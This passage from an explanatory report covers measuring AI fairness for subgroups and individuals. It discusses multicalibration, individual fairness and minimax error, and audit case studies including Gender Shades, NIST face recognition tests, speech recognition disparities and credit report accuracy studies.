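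| False reports of a conviction | Ethnic group A | Ethnic group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 900 of 8,100 (11%) | 0 of 900 (0%) | 900 of 9,000 (10%) |
| Women | 0 of 900 (0%) | 100 of 100 (100%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Both | 900 of 9,000 (10%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) |

Men, women, group A and group B all have a false positive rate of exactly 10%, but the system falsely reports a conviction for every woman in group B. This is possible because the four cells differ in size. To balance the totals, men in group A must also have a rate above 10%, but there are so many of them that it rises only to 11%. In the original example, the cells are the same size and the classifier accepts only Black men and white women, so two opposite cells are affected equally.

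Kearns and colleagues proposed checking a very large collection of subgroups instead of a few. Twenty yes-or-no attributes divide people into about a million cells, and the difficulty is mostly computational. The researchers proved that finding an unfairly treated subgroup is equivalent to a known problem called weak agnostic learning. Roughly, an auditor tries to predict the system's decisions from people's protected attributes alone. If some rule does this better than chance, it picks out a group that the system treats differently. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can solve every case, but ordinary learning methods often work in practice. Kearns and colleagues used such methods on a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes to train classifiers that had approximately equal false positive rates across a large class of subgroups and remained usefully accurate.

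Their measure still gives small groups little protection. It multiplies the gap between a group's false positive rate and the overall rate by the share of the population that is both in the group and truly negative. For the women in group B, that is 90 percentage points times 1%, or 0.9%. The men in group A also score 0.9%, although their rate is barely above average. An auditor who tolerated violations of up to 1% would pass the system. Kearns and colleagues included this weighting because testers can't reliably estimate rates for very small groups.

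Checking only the intersections can also miss unfairness to a large group, such as all women. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) points out that this can happen when some intersections contain very few people, even if a system treats most intersections fairly. Broad categories can also hide variation within them. According to *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025), Movva and colleagues found that the performance of clinical risk models often varied more within four common ethnic groups than between them.

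### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues developed a similar idea for calibration, independently of Kearns and colleagues. Calibration within a group still allows discrimination, since a lender could penalise a group's reliable applicants by giving every member the group's average score. Their multicalibration requires calibration within every subgroup on a long list. If members of a listed subgroup receive a prediction of 70%, about 70% of them must turn out to have the predicted outcome.

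The list can include any subgroup that makes up at least a chosen share γ of the population and can be identified from the available data by a simple procedure, such as a combination of four attributes or a small decision tree. Subgroups may overlap and don't have to be demographic.

The algorithm works by repeated correction:

1. It starts by giving everyone a prediction of 50%.
2. It takes a subgroup and selects the members whose current predictions are about the same.
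3. It compares their average prediction with how often the outcome occurred among them, using a sample of people whose outcomes it knows.
4. If the two differ by more than a set tolerance, it shifts all of those members' predictions by the difference.
5. It repeats this for other subgroups and prediction levels, ignoring very small sets of people, until it finds nothing left to correct.

Suppose half the applicants in a district have steady jobs and always repay, and the rest never repay. A prediction of 50% for everyone is correct on average across the district but too low for applicants with steady jobs, so the algorithm raises their predictions to 100%. The applicants still at 50% never repay, so it then lowers their predictions to zero. Each correction brings the predictions closer to people's true probabilities by at least a minimum amount, so the process has to end.

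Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that multicalibrating an existing predictor makes it at worst slightly less accurate, and that large changes to its predictions are always improvements. *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing* (2026) applied multicalibration to motor insurance and found that it improved the performance of the premiums, although imposing fairness generally makes predictions less accurate.

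Multiaccuracy takes less computation than multicalibration, but it requires only that predictions be right on average in each subgroup. A system could therefore predict 100% for half a subgroup and 0% for the rest when everyone's true probability is 50%. *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (2025) shows that adding calibration over the whole population makes multiaccuracy considerably more powerful with a similar amount of computation, though still weaker than multicalibration. If a dataset doesn't record people's groups, *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) shows that stand-ins for the missing labels can still provide some guarantees.

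For errors that fall on particular people, multicalibration has three gaps. The definition exempts a share of each subgroup equal to the tolerance. At a tolerance of 1%, a subgroup of 1,000 people can contain ten whose predictions are arbitrarily wrong, as many people as System B harms. The required sample also grows steeply as the protected subgroups get smaller. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound, adding subgroups to the list barely increases the required sample, but reducing the minimum size from 1% of the population to 0.1% multiplies it by about 32. For a subgroup of one, the bound exceeds the whole population. Multicalibration also can't correct errors in the data itself. If someone is wrongly recorded as having defaulted, a multicalibrated system learns from that record.

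### Individual fairness

Individual fairness does without groups. In *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), Dwork, Hardt and colleagues required a system to treat similar people similarly. For every two people x and y, someone must first specify a distance d(x, y) between 0 and 1 that measures how different they are for the task at hand. The system gives each person a probability of each outcome, written M(x) and M(y), and these probabilities may differ by at most the distance between the two people:

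difference between M(x) and M(y) ≤ d(x, y)

If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 70% chance of approval, the other's chance must be between 60% and 80%. This requirement rules out some unfairness that group measures allow. A lender could approve 30% of each group, choosing the most reliable applicants in one group and choosing at random in the other. That satisfies statistical parity, but a reliable applicant in the second group has a much lower chance than a similar applicant in the first.

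Individual fairness is difficult to apply because someone has to choose how to measure the distance between people. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes a company with three applicants for two jobs. The first has a bachelor's degree and a year of experience, and the second has a master's degree and a year of experience. The company has to decide whether the first applicant is closer to the second or to the third, and by how much. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, wrote that the need for such a measure had prevented anyone from using individual fairness in practice, and proposed learning one from the judgements of an unbiased human expert. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, assumed that a developer could ask for only a limited number of distances. They guaranteed only that similar subpopulations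 receive similar treatment, which is again a guarantee about groups.

The distance is easier to choose for factual statements. When testers ask a chatbot whether people have criminal convictions, any two people without one are alike for this question, so the distance between them is zero. If the chatbot always calls one of them a murderer and never accuses the other, it violates individual fairness as badly as possible. Testing for individual fairness therefore reveals this kind of error, which group averages hide. But it does not measure accuracy, and a chatbot that falsely accused everyone would pass, so testers would also need to report an error rate.

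### How one person can bear every error

Castro and Loi explain why equal error rates across groups can't guarantee individuals equal chances of an error. A false positive rate is calculated over a group, but many systems always give the same output for the same input. A member of a group with a 10% false positive rate may therefore have a 0% or a 100% chance of a false positive.

This can happen even if the rates are equal for every subgroup that testers can define. Suppose they divide 10,000 people by two sexes, five age bands and ten regions into 100 cells of 100 people, and the system makes 100 decisions about each person. In every cell, it gets all 100 decisions about one person wrong and makes no other mistakes. Each cell has an error rate of 1%, and so does any combination of cells, such as all women or everyone over 60 in two of the regions. A test of every combination would find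 no disparity, even though the system is wrong every time about 100 of the people.

Testers could add more attributes until each of those people was alone in a cell. Kearns and colleagues argue that fairness can't apply to every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect classifier is "unfair" to the set of people it misclassified. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a similar problem. If an auditor notices afterwards that a group did better than predicted, the auditor can't tell whether the algorithm overlooked something or the group was lucky. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) concludes that only the best possible predictor, which knows everyone's true probability, is calibrated for every individual.

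These objections are strongest when each person has only one outcome. A borrower either repays or doesn't, and nobody can rerun the loan to see whether the prediction was wrong only by chance. But testers who know that a man has no convictions can ask a chatbot about him 100 times in different ways. If it accuses him of a crime every time, chance is an implausible explanation, and the testers can see the problem without assigning him to a group.

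Recent theory has narrowed the gap between group and individual guarantees in several ways. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, adapt a principle called Fair Equality of Chances. It requires the whole distribution of harm, not just the average, to be the same in every group among people with an equal claim to good treatment. A system that spread its errors evenly over one group, like System A, and concentrated them on a few people in another, like System B, would fail even if the averages were equal. But a system that treated both groups like System B would pass.

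*Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) uses randomness to treat similar people similarly. A lender with a fixed cut-off of 600 points accepts someone with 601 and rejects someone with 599. If the lender draws the cut-off at random between 550 and 650, their chances of approval differ by only two percentage points. The paper extends this approach to several groups by allowing each its own distribution of cut-offs. Randomness spreads repeated errors across people only if the system makes a new draw for each decision, because a single reused cut-off would reject the same people every time.

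Improving fairness between groups doesn't have to make treatment within them more uneven. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* tested for this using generalised entropy on two datasets and found that its method's gains between groups did not come at the expense of individuals within them. Much of the work connecting multigroup fairness with learning instead uses fairness conditions to derive guarantees about how well a system learns, according to *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026).

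### Worst-group error and levelling down

The lender in the first table could equalise overall error rates by making its system worse for Group 2. Raising that group's error rate from 16% to 28% would add 120 wrong decisions without correcting any in Group 1. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a long-standing objection to valuing equality for its own sake. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) gives the example of ten people who each need five units of food to survive when there are only 40 units. If everyone got four units, all ten would die, whereas unequal shares could save eight.

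Minimax fairness avoids the problem by minimising worst-group error instead of the gap between groups. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, explain why this leaves no group worse off than under equal error rates. Suppose the best model with equal error rates has a rate of 28% for every group. The minimax model has the lowest worst-group error of any available model, so none of its groups can be above 28%, and some may be well below it. They consider this especially important where nearly everyone affected is disadvantaged, as when a system predicts which children are at risk of abuse, because making predictions worse for some of these children would not come at the expense of a privileged group.

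Minimax fairness can cause many more errors overall to achieve a small improvement for the worst group, so Diana and colleagues also offer a version that minimises total error while keeping every group's error below a chosen ceiling. Several models can also have the same worst-group error, and some have needlessly high error rates for the other groups. *M²FGB* (2025) describes a condition, "no unnecessary harm", meant to rule out such models. Minimax is trivial when applied only to false positives, because a system that never predicts a positive has a false positive rate of zero in every group. For example, a chatbot that refused to discuss anyone's criminal record would never falsely accuse anyone of having one.

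Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) proposed "levelling up", which requires every group to reach a minimum standard but doesn't require the groups to be equal. Hertweck and colleagues accept that enforcing equality can level people down, but they dispute the assumption that group measures express an ideal of equality. In their view, a theory of justice sets out how benefits should be distributed among individuals. Real systems always fall short of it, and group measures are for checking whether the shortfalls fall disproportionately on some groups. Someone who thinks only that everyone should receive enough can still object if most of the people without enough belong to one group. On this view, a minimum standard could miss an injustice. If 90% of every group must have enough, a system passes when one group reaches 100% and another 90%, though some people would see the gap as unfair.

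The two positions are compatible in practice. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines an equality requirement with a minimum for each group, which prevents a developer from closing the gap by making the better-off group worse off. If the lender set Group 2's minimum at the group's current accuracy, it would have to close the gap by improving its predictions for Group 1.

Neither minimax nor levelling up necessarily helps the worst-off individuals, because both usually rely on group averages. Suppose one group has an average error rate of 2% because the system is always wrong about two of its 100 members, while everyone in another group has an error rate of 5%. Minimax would lower the second group's error rate and do nothing for the two people with the worst results. Hertweck and colleagues suggest looking at the worst-off 5% of people instead, which is the same as CVaR.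 They also suggest checking whether each group has its fair share of those people, and comparing the worst-off 5% within each group.

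## Audits that compare error rates between groups

Researchers, journalists and government agencies have compared error rates between groups in real systems, most often ones that analyse faces or transcribe speech. They have found large gaps that overall error rates did not show. However, when groups are defined by several attributes at once, they soon contain too few people for a reliable error rate.

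### How testers design a comparison

*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) sets out the choices testers make when they compare groups. These choices affect what testers can conclude.

Testers first decide whether they want to establish that a gap exists or to find its cause. They may look at people whom a system has already judged, as the news organisation ProPublica did with defendants' COMPAS scores, or estimate how the system would treat people in future. They also decide how conclusive the evidence needs to be. A confirmatory evaluation states its hypotheses in advance and accounts for everything else that could affect performance, such as lighting or age. An exploratory evaluation looks for gaps that deserve further study, so its design can be looser. Barocas and colleagues regard most well-known audits as exploratory.

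What a test can cover depends on who runs it and where. Outsiders may be more credible than developers, but they usually see only a system's outputs. Developers can test individual components and fix problems before release, though they seldom publish the results. A laboratory test of an office entrance's face recognition system, using stored photos, would leave out the lighting at the door and any guard who can overrule the system.

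Testers then choose which groups to compare. Social categories such as race and gender matter because they are often linked to disadvantage, but deciding who belongs to which category is difficult, and some people may not want to be labeled. Observable traits such as skin tone avoid part of this difficulty, though they support conclusions about race only if they are a good stand-in for it.

Groups can also differ in ways other than the attribute under study, and testers can handle this in three ways. They can use data that reflect the system's real users and surroundings, which shows the gap people experience but not its cause. They can hold other factors constant, for example by using only well-lit photos, but this may hide a real gap because poor lighting makes faces with darker skin especially hard to detect. Or they can deliberately vary the other factors and record them, which gives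 the strongest evidence but takes the most resources.

The choice of measure determines which harms an audit can find. When a system controls entry to an office, a false negative keeps an employee out, while a false positive lets a stranger in and mainly harms the employer. An audit of only one type of error would miss differences between groups in the other. In one of Barocas and colleagues' examples, the false negative rate is 1% for women and 10% for non-binary people. Reporting only the difference of 9 percentage points would obscure the fact that non-binary people face ten times the risk. Even a carefully designed comparison is meaningless if the answer key contains mistakes that nobody can trace.

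### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that label faces as male or female, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They found that about 80% and 86% of the people in two existing test sets had lighter skin. One set contained only 22 darker-skinned women among 500 people. They therefore built their own set from the official photos of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale, and the researchers called the three lightest types "lighter" and the other three "darker". The table gives the share of each group that the programs misclassified in April and May 2017.

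| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| All women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| All darker-skinned people | 12.9% | 16.5% | 22.4% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the sample but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the program. An audit by gender alone or skin type alone would have found a gap but understated it. Auditors also couldn't have worked out the error rate for darker-skinned women from the rates for the other three groups. Compared with its error rate for lighter-skinned men, Microsoft's program had a rate 6.0 percentage points higher for darker-skinned men and 1.7 points higher for lighter-skinned women. If those two differences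 added up, its error rate for darker-skinned women would have been 7.7%, but it was 20.8%.

Differences in the photos could also explain the results, since the European ones tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African members, who had photos of comparable quality and a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and nobody else. The researchers cautioned that skin tone itself may not be the cause, since darker skin may go together with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the programs' training data. The study also didn't account for age, hairstyle or glasses, so in Barocas and colleagues' terms it was exploratory.

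These scores are for software from 2017. According to Barocas and colleagues, follow-up work found that the study had prompted all three companies to address the gaps. One of them later stopped developing face-based systems, and another said it would not sell face recognition to US police departments.

### Speech recognition for Black and white speakers

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. It measured the word error rate, which is the number of words a system substitutes, omits or inserts, divided by the number of words the person said. If a system substitutes three words in a 20-word sentence, omits one and inserts one, its word error rate is 25%. All five systems had much higher rates for Black speakers than for white speakers.

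The researchers also compared Black and white speakers saying the same sequence of words. Barocas and colleagues explain that differences in vocabulary or grammar could not have caused the gap in error rates in this comparison, so the researchers could be fairly sure that the fault lay in the part of each system that models sound.

In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) reanalysed 4,282 of the study's recordings, each 5 to 50 seconds long. Half came from Black speakers and half from white speakers. Black men had the highest error rates, followed by Black women, white men and white women.

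However, the 4,282 recordings came from only 105 people, about 41 each. One person's recordings tend to produce similar error rates, so treating every recording as an independent test exaggerates how certain the results are. Herlihy and colleagues therefore averaged the error rates for each speaker and repeated the analysis with 105 data points. The margins of error grew substantially. Race and gender each still helped to explain the differences. The original analysis had also seemed to show that particular combinations of race and gender had an effect beyond the two separate ones (p < 0.001), but the new analysis no longer supported this, although such an effect could still exist.

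### Face recognition from 2019 to 2026

Unlike gender classifiers, which label a face, face recognition systems decide whose face it is. They score how similar two photos are and declare a match if the score reaches a threshold. A false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person, and a false positive is a match between two different people. The operator can move the threshold to reduce one kind of error, but this increases the other. A system normally uses one threshold for everyone, which can produce more false negatives for one group and more false positives for another.

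The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition algorithms that companies submit. In 2019 it published a large study, which found that most of the algorithms performed differently for different demographic groups. The causes of some gaps were uncertain. For instance, the study found more false negatives for Asian people than for Black or white people, but NIST noted that differences in the time between each person's two photos might be responsible.

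NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page the agency keeps updated, explains why false negatives and false positives need different remedies. False negatives depend strongly on image quality, so better lighting and a camera at the right height can reduce them. False positives vary between groups even in excellent photos, and one possible cause is that a group is under-represented in the training data. To measure false positives, NIST compares photos of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth. It sets the threshold so that each algorithm wrongly matches about one pair in 33,000 overall, then calculates the rate for each of 50 groups defined by two sexes, five age bands and five regions. The page ranks algorithms by several summary measures, including the ratio of the highest group's rate to the lowest group's and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality.

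The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cautions against looking only at ratios. In one example, Black women had ten times the false match rate of white men, but their rate was only 0.1%. The association, a trade body, adds that many of the worst algorithms are unlikely to reach the market. The argument about ratios is reasonable for a phone that compares a face with its owner's, but weaker for a search through a large database, where each additional photo adds a chance of error. If an algorithm compares a woman with 1,000 similar women and each comparison has a 0.1% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one is 63%. At 0.01%, it would be about 10%. An operator would raise the threshold for such a search, but a single threshold would still leave the groups with different rates.

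In recent tests of database searches, the gap in error rates between groups varies widely by algorithm. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a test in which algorithms search a database of about 350,000 people for matches to photos of about 650,000 people. NIST counts a false alarm when someone who isn't in the database matches someone who is. It has no detailed records of ethnicity, so it forms eight groups by sex and region of birth. With one algorithm, the false alarm rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for Eastern European women. With another, no group's rate was more than three times the rate for Eastern European women.

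NIST warns that these ratios depend partly on who is in the database. It contained 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 Eastern European women, which gave an East Asian woman more chances of a false match. If false alarms mostly involve people of the same sex and region, and rise in proportion to their number, the difference in numbers accounts for a factor of about 3.4 and leaves a gap of roughly 60 times. In another NIST example, West African women had about 19 times the false alarm rate of Eastern European women, although the database held only 10,675 West African women. The same adjustment widens that gap to about 50 times.

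Error rates still differed between groups in 2026. *Face Recognition* (2026), a talk by the NIST scientist Patrick Grother, includes a chart showing a false alarm in about one search in 16 for East Asian women, compared with about one in 1,300 for Eastern European men. Another chart shows that, for men aged 20 to 35, the false match rate of a single algorithm that compares pairs of photos ranged from one in 24,000 to one in 1,550, depending on where the men were born.

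Overall accuracy is still very high. Grother says that a leading recent algorithm will find the right person every time if that person is in the database and the photos are reasonably good, recent and unaltered, though he lists demographics among the exceptions. One such factor is age. When one algorithm searched for people ten years after they were photographed in their early teens, it missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men. It was most accurate for people aged 30 to 60, and outside the teenage years it recognised men more easily than women.

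### When groups become too small

NIST can divide its data into 50 groups because it has photos of hundreds of thousands of people. Most testers have far fewer. Herlihy and colleagues give the example of a test on 5,000 patients with diabetes. Of these, 2,689 are women, 620 are women over 80, and six are Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by two genders, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories makes 32 groups, and nearly half of them contain fewer than 25 patients.

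An error rate based on six people is almost useless. If a system is wrong about 20% of patients in a group, a sample of six has a 26% chance of containing no errors, and the standard error is 16 percentage points. With a sample of 620, the standard error would be 1.6 points. Some measures use even fewer people than the full sample. For example, the false negative rate of a system that predicts who will return to hospital is calculated only from patients who did return.

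Testers often leave small groups out or merge them into a category such as "other", which can hide the people who fare worst. They may also assume that groups don't differ because the test detected no difference. Herlihy and colleagues detected no variation in false negative rates across the diabetes groups, but they declined to conclude that the system treated the groups equally because the margins of error were so wide.

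### Borrowing data from other groups

A small group's own data are noisy, but the results for everyone else also contain some information about it. Statisticians combine the two by moving the group's raw error rate part of the way towards a pooled rate for the whole sample. One standard version is:

estimate = pooled rate + w × (raw rate − pooled rate), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here n is the number of people in the group, σ² is the variance of a single result, and τ is the typical amount by which groups' true rates differ from the pooled rate. The weight w is closer to 0 for a small group and close to 1 for a large one, so a large group's estimate stays near its raw rate. The table shows results for a system with a pooled error rate of 10%, which makes σ² equal to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and an assumed τ of 5 percentage points.

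| Group | Raw rate | Pooled rate | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people, 4 errors | 40% | 10% | 16.5% |
| 10 people, no errors | 0% | 10% | 7.8% |
| 200 people, 80 errors | 40% | 10% | 35.4% |

The large correction to the first group is reasonable when testers compare many groups, because a small group can show a high error rate by luck. A group of ten with a true error rate of 10% has only a 1.3% chance of four or more errors, but if testers examine 32 such groups, the chance that at least one has four or more is 34%. Accepting every raw rate without correction would therefore produce frequent false alarms about groups that the system treats no worse than others.

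Herlihy and colleagues' structured regression method uses more specific information than a single pooled rate. It estimates a group's error rate by starting from a common value and adjusting it for race, age, gender and the combination of the three, as well as for facts such as how often the patients had recently been in hospital. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can therefore draw on data from other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. A penalty discourages large adjustments. The method returns the raw rates if there is no penalty, and gives every group the same rate if the penalty is very large. The researchers choose a value in between by repeatedly holding out a tenth of the data and checking which penalty leads to the best predictions for it.

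To test the method, they treated 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population, drew samples of 5,000 and compared the estimates with the true rates. Structured regression was much more accurate than the raw rates, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Simpler formulas like the one above were about as accurate, but structured regression has established ways to calculate margins of error, and those margins were up to 20% narrower than the usual ones.

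*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method that can also use results from other organisations. Many customers may buy the same model and test it on their own users. If they share each group's size and average error, but not the underlying records, each can use the others' results to improve its own estimates. The method treats the effects of sex, age, race and their combinations as random quantities and estimates from the data how much each tends to vary. It chooses these values using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that estimates how far off a set of results is when the right answers are unknown.

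Khodak and colleagues trained a model on Californian census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then measured its errors in the other 49 states and Puerto Rico. Using small samples from each place, SureMap, their method for estimating group error rates, typically halved the inaccuracy of the raw rates and improved on them in all but two of the 50 places. They also divided speech recordings among 20 artificial "customers", and SureMap was two to three and a half times as accurate as the raw rates for every customer.

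Combined estimates are more accurate on average across groups, but they can be less accurate for a group that really is different. If the true error rate of the first group in the table is 40%, the combined estimate of 16.5% hides most of the problem. Borrowing data from similar groups doesn't necessarily prevent this. In Gender Shades, the results for darker-skinned men and lighter-skinned women would have suggested that Microsoft's program had an error rate of about 8% for darker-skinned women. The sample included 271 of these women, enough for their own data to outweigh that guess. With only six, a method that relied on the other groups could have missed the study's main finding.

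Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates lean towards smaller gaps and could make a system look fairer than it is, so testers should also examine the margins of error. Publishing the raw counts beside the estimates would also help, because readers could then see that the 16.5% came from four errors about ten people. Where possible, the best response is to collect more data on any group whose raw rate stands out.

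### Differences between people in the same group

More data on a group makes the estimate of its average error rate more precise but doesn't necessarily show which members bear the errors. In Gender Shades, IBM's program misclassified about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women. Because the study used only one photo of each person, the program could misclassify the same 94 women in every photo or all 271 in about a third of their photos.

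NIST's much larger search test has a similar limitation because it averages only about 1.3 search photos per person. Some people in a group almost certainly face a higher risk than others. Grother names twins and siblings as a cause of high similarity scores between different people, and about 0.7% of people in the United States are identical twins. A woman whose twin is in a database could trigger a false alarm in nearly every search yet barely change the rate for her sex and region.

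The speech recordings suit this question better because most speakers supplied many of them. Herlihy and colleagues averaged the errors across each speaker's recordings to correct their margins of error, which also gives an error rate for each person. But the worst-off 5% of 105 speakers is only about five people, so measuring that group's error rates reliably would require many more speakers.

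## Audits that check errors person by person

To find out which people an AI system's errors fall on, testers have to sample people rather than outputs. They collect many of the system's statements or decisions about each person, check them with the person or against reliable records, and report how error rates vary from person to person. They can then apply CVaR or any other tail measure to those rates.

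Finding a rare problem takes a large sample. If a system harms 1% of people, as System B does, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one person it harms. If it harms one person in 10,000, the sample needs about 30,000 people for the same chance. Testers can save effort by asking the system a few questions about each person, then many more about anyone it gets wrong. This works well for errors that appear every time, but a short first round would miss some that appear only occasionally.

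### Goats, lambs and wolves

Some of the earliest evidence comes from speaker recognition, which works like face recognition but compares a recording with a stored model of the claimed speaker's voice. In a 1997 evaluation, choosing different random sets of speakers changed the rate of false alarms (false positives) by a factor of nine at the same rate of misses (false negatives).

Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998), in *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, defined four types of speaker:

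- *Sheep* are the majority, whom systems recognise reasonably well.
- *Goats* are hard to recognise and account for a disproportionate share of misses.
- *Lambs* are easy to imitate, so systems often accept other people's recordings as theirs.
- *Wolves* are good at passing as other people.

To test whether these differences were real, the researchers used telephone recordings from NIST's 1998 evaluation. They kept only women's recordings made with one type of microphone, so that differences in equipment wouldn't look like differences between speakers. To look for goats, they took the 39 women with at least five test recordings and scored each woman's recordings against her own voice model.

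They then applied the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the scores together and adds up each speaker's ranks. If the speakers didn't differ, each woman's scores would be scattered through the ranking. With three speakers and five recordings each, for example, a particular speaker would then have a one in 3,003 chance of getting all five of the lowest scores. The differences among the 39 women were significant at the 1% level, and related tests for lambs and wolves gave the same result.

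The most goat-like quarter of the women, about ten people, accounted for 75% of the misses. This figure probably rests on about five misses, because the researchers set the threshold to give a miss rate of 1% and had only 535 recordings to compare with the speaker's own model. Five misses can affect at most five women, so they would look concentrated even if everyone faced the same risk. The significance test is better evidence because it uses every score.

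Doddington and colleagues suspected that people vary continuously rather than forming separate classes of animal, and that some differences came from circumstances such as the type of phone a person used. They found no apparent connection between being a goat and being a lamb or a wolf. The recordings came from a single collection of calls, so an auditor would have to test the same women again to learn whether they were still goats years later.

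### The credit report study

A much larger per-person audit covered credit reports, which American lenders, insurers, employers and landlords use to make decisions about people. Congress ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to study how accurate these reports were, and the agency first ran small pilots. The FTC's *Third Interim Report to Congress Under Section 319 of the FACT Act* (2008) describes one in which 7 of 128 participants (5.5%) had confirmed material errors, meaning errors that could affect their credit standing. The agency warned that a national estimate would need a much larger and more representative sample.

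For the main study, published in 2012, researchers recruited 1,001 people whose demographics and credit scores matched those of the general public. A trained assistant helped each participant check their reports from the three national credit bureaus for material errors. The researchers encouraged anyone who found one to dispute it through the ordinary legal process. They then obtained the reports again, treated any resulting change as a confirmed error, and compared the person's credit scores before and after the correction.

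Maneesha Mithal, an FTC official, gave most of the results in testimony to the US Senate. The last row of the table comes from the agency's announcement of the study.

| Stage | People | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed their reports | 1,001 | 100% |
| Disputed a possible material error | 262 | 26% |
| Had a report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a credit score changed as a result | 129 | 13% |
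| Moved to a better credit tier | about 50 | 5% |
| Had a score change of more than 100 points | about 4 | 0.4% |

About one person in five had a confirmed error, but only one in 20 had an error serious enough that they would likely pay more for a loan. The last row is the least certain because it is based on about four people.

The study's error rate also depends on whether reports or people are counted. A handout on the Utah Legislature's website cites the same data under the heading that 97.8% of credit reports are "materially accurate". The other 2.2%, about 65 of the 2,968 reports that participants reviewed, had an error large enough to raise the cost of credit. These reports belonged to about 50 people, an average of about 1.3 each. The share of reports affected is less than half the share of people affected because each person has three reports and an error in any one of them can do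 damage.

Treating a change as proof of an error could bias the results in either direction, because a bureau might alter a correct entry or refuse to alter a wrong one. Participants could also overlook errors, and they had little reason to dispute those that raised their scores. The bureaus made no change for 56 of the 262 people who filed disputes. If all 56 were right, the share of people with an error would rise from 21% to 26%.

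In 2015, the FTC followed up with participants with unresolved disputes. Most still believed that at least some of the disputed information was wrong. They may have been mistaken, but their answers show why an audit should return to the same people after a correction process ends.

Sampling error alone can't explain the gap between the pilot's 5.5% and the main study's 21%, because the pilot's sample of 128 gives a plausible range of roughly 2% to 11%. Differences in who took part or in what counted as a confirmed error may explain it.

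### When two people share a name

A file can also be wrong because it describes someone else. Mithal's testimony described the FTC's allegations that HireRight, a company that screens job applicants, had in numerous cases included another person's records in its reports. The agency also alleged that the company listed the same criminal offence more than once. HireRight agreed to an order that included a $2.6 million penalty.

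The US Supreme Court case *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) involved this kind of conflation. In 2002, the credit bureau TransUnion began selling businesses an extra check against a US Treasury list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. If a customer's first and last names matched a name on the list, TransUnion added an alert to the credit report. According to a summary from the law firm Severson, TransUnion compared only names at that time, so it didn't use even a date of birth to tell people apart.

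Sergio Ramirez discovered his alert when he tried to buy a car. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that the salesman refused to sell him one. Ramirez also cancelled a holiday because the alert worried him, according to Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021). SCOTUSblog recounts that when he contacted TransUnion, it sent him two mailings that again described him as a potential match, this time for two names on the list.

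Chance played little part in this error. A rule that compares only names gives the same result whenever it checks the same person against the same list, so only people who share a name with someone on the list get false alerts, and they get one every time. An average would hide this almost completely. The lawsuit's class had 8,185 members, and for a bureau with files on 200 million people, that many false alerts would be an error rate of 0.004%.

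The same error also affected people very differently. TransUnion had sent reports with the alert to businesses for 1,853 members of the class, but not for the other 6,332. No other member submitted evidence of harm like Ramirez's. The Court held, five to four, that only people whom the violation had concretely harmed could seek damages. The decision overturned most of a $40 million judgment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). A per-person audit can record the same distinctions by counting how many people have a false record and how many of those records reach someone else, and by tracking what happens next.

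Language models can also mistake two people for one when they have only a name to go on. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tested five models on historical records from the Mongol world, asking whether two records concerned the same person. In five of the pairs, different people had identically written names. Given only the names, every model scored zero out of five. Nobody could have told these people apart by name alone, so the sensible response was to abstain, but only one answer across all the models did so. When also given historical evidence, the models were right about at least 86% of the names written in different languages or scripts.

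### Asking people what a chatbot gets wrong about them

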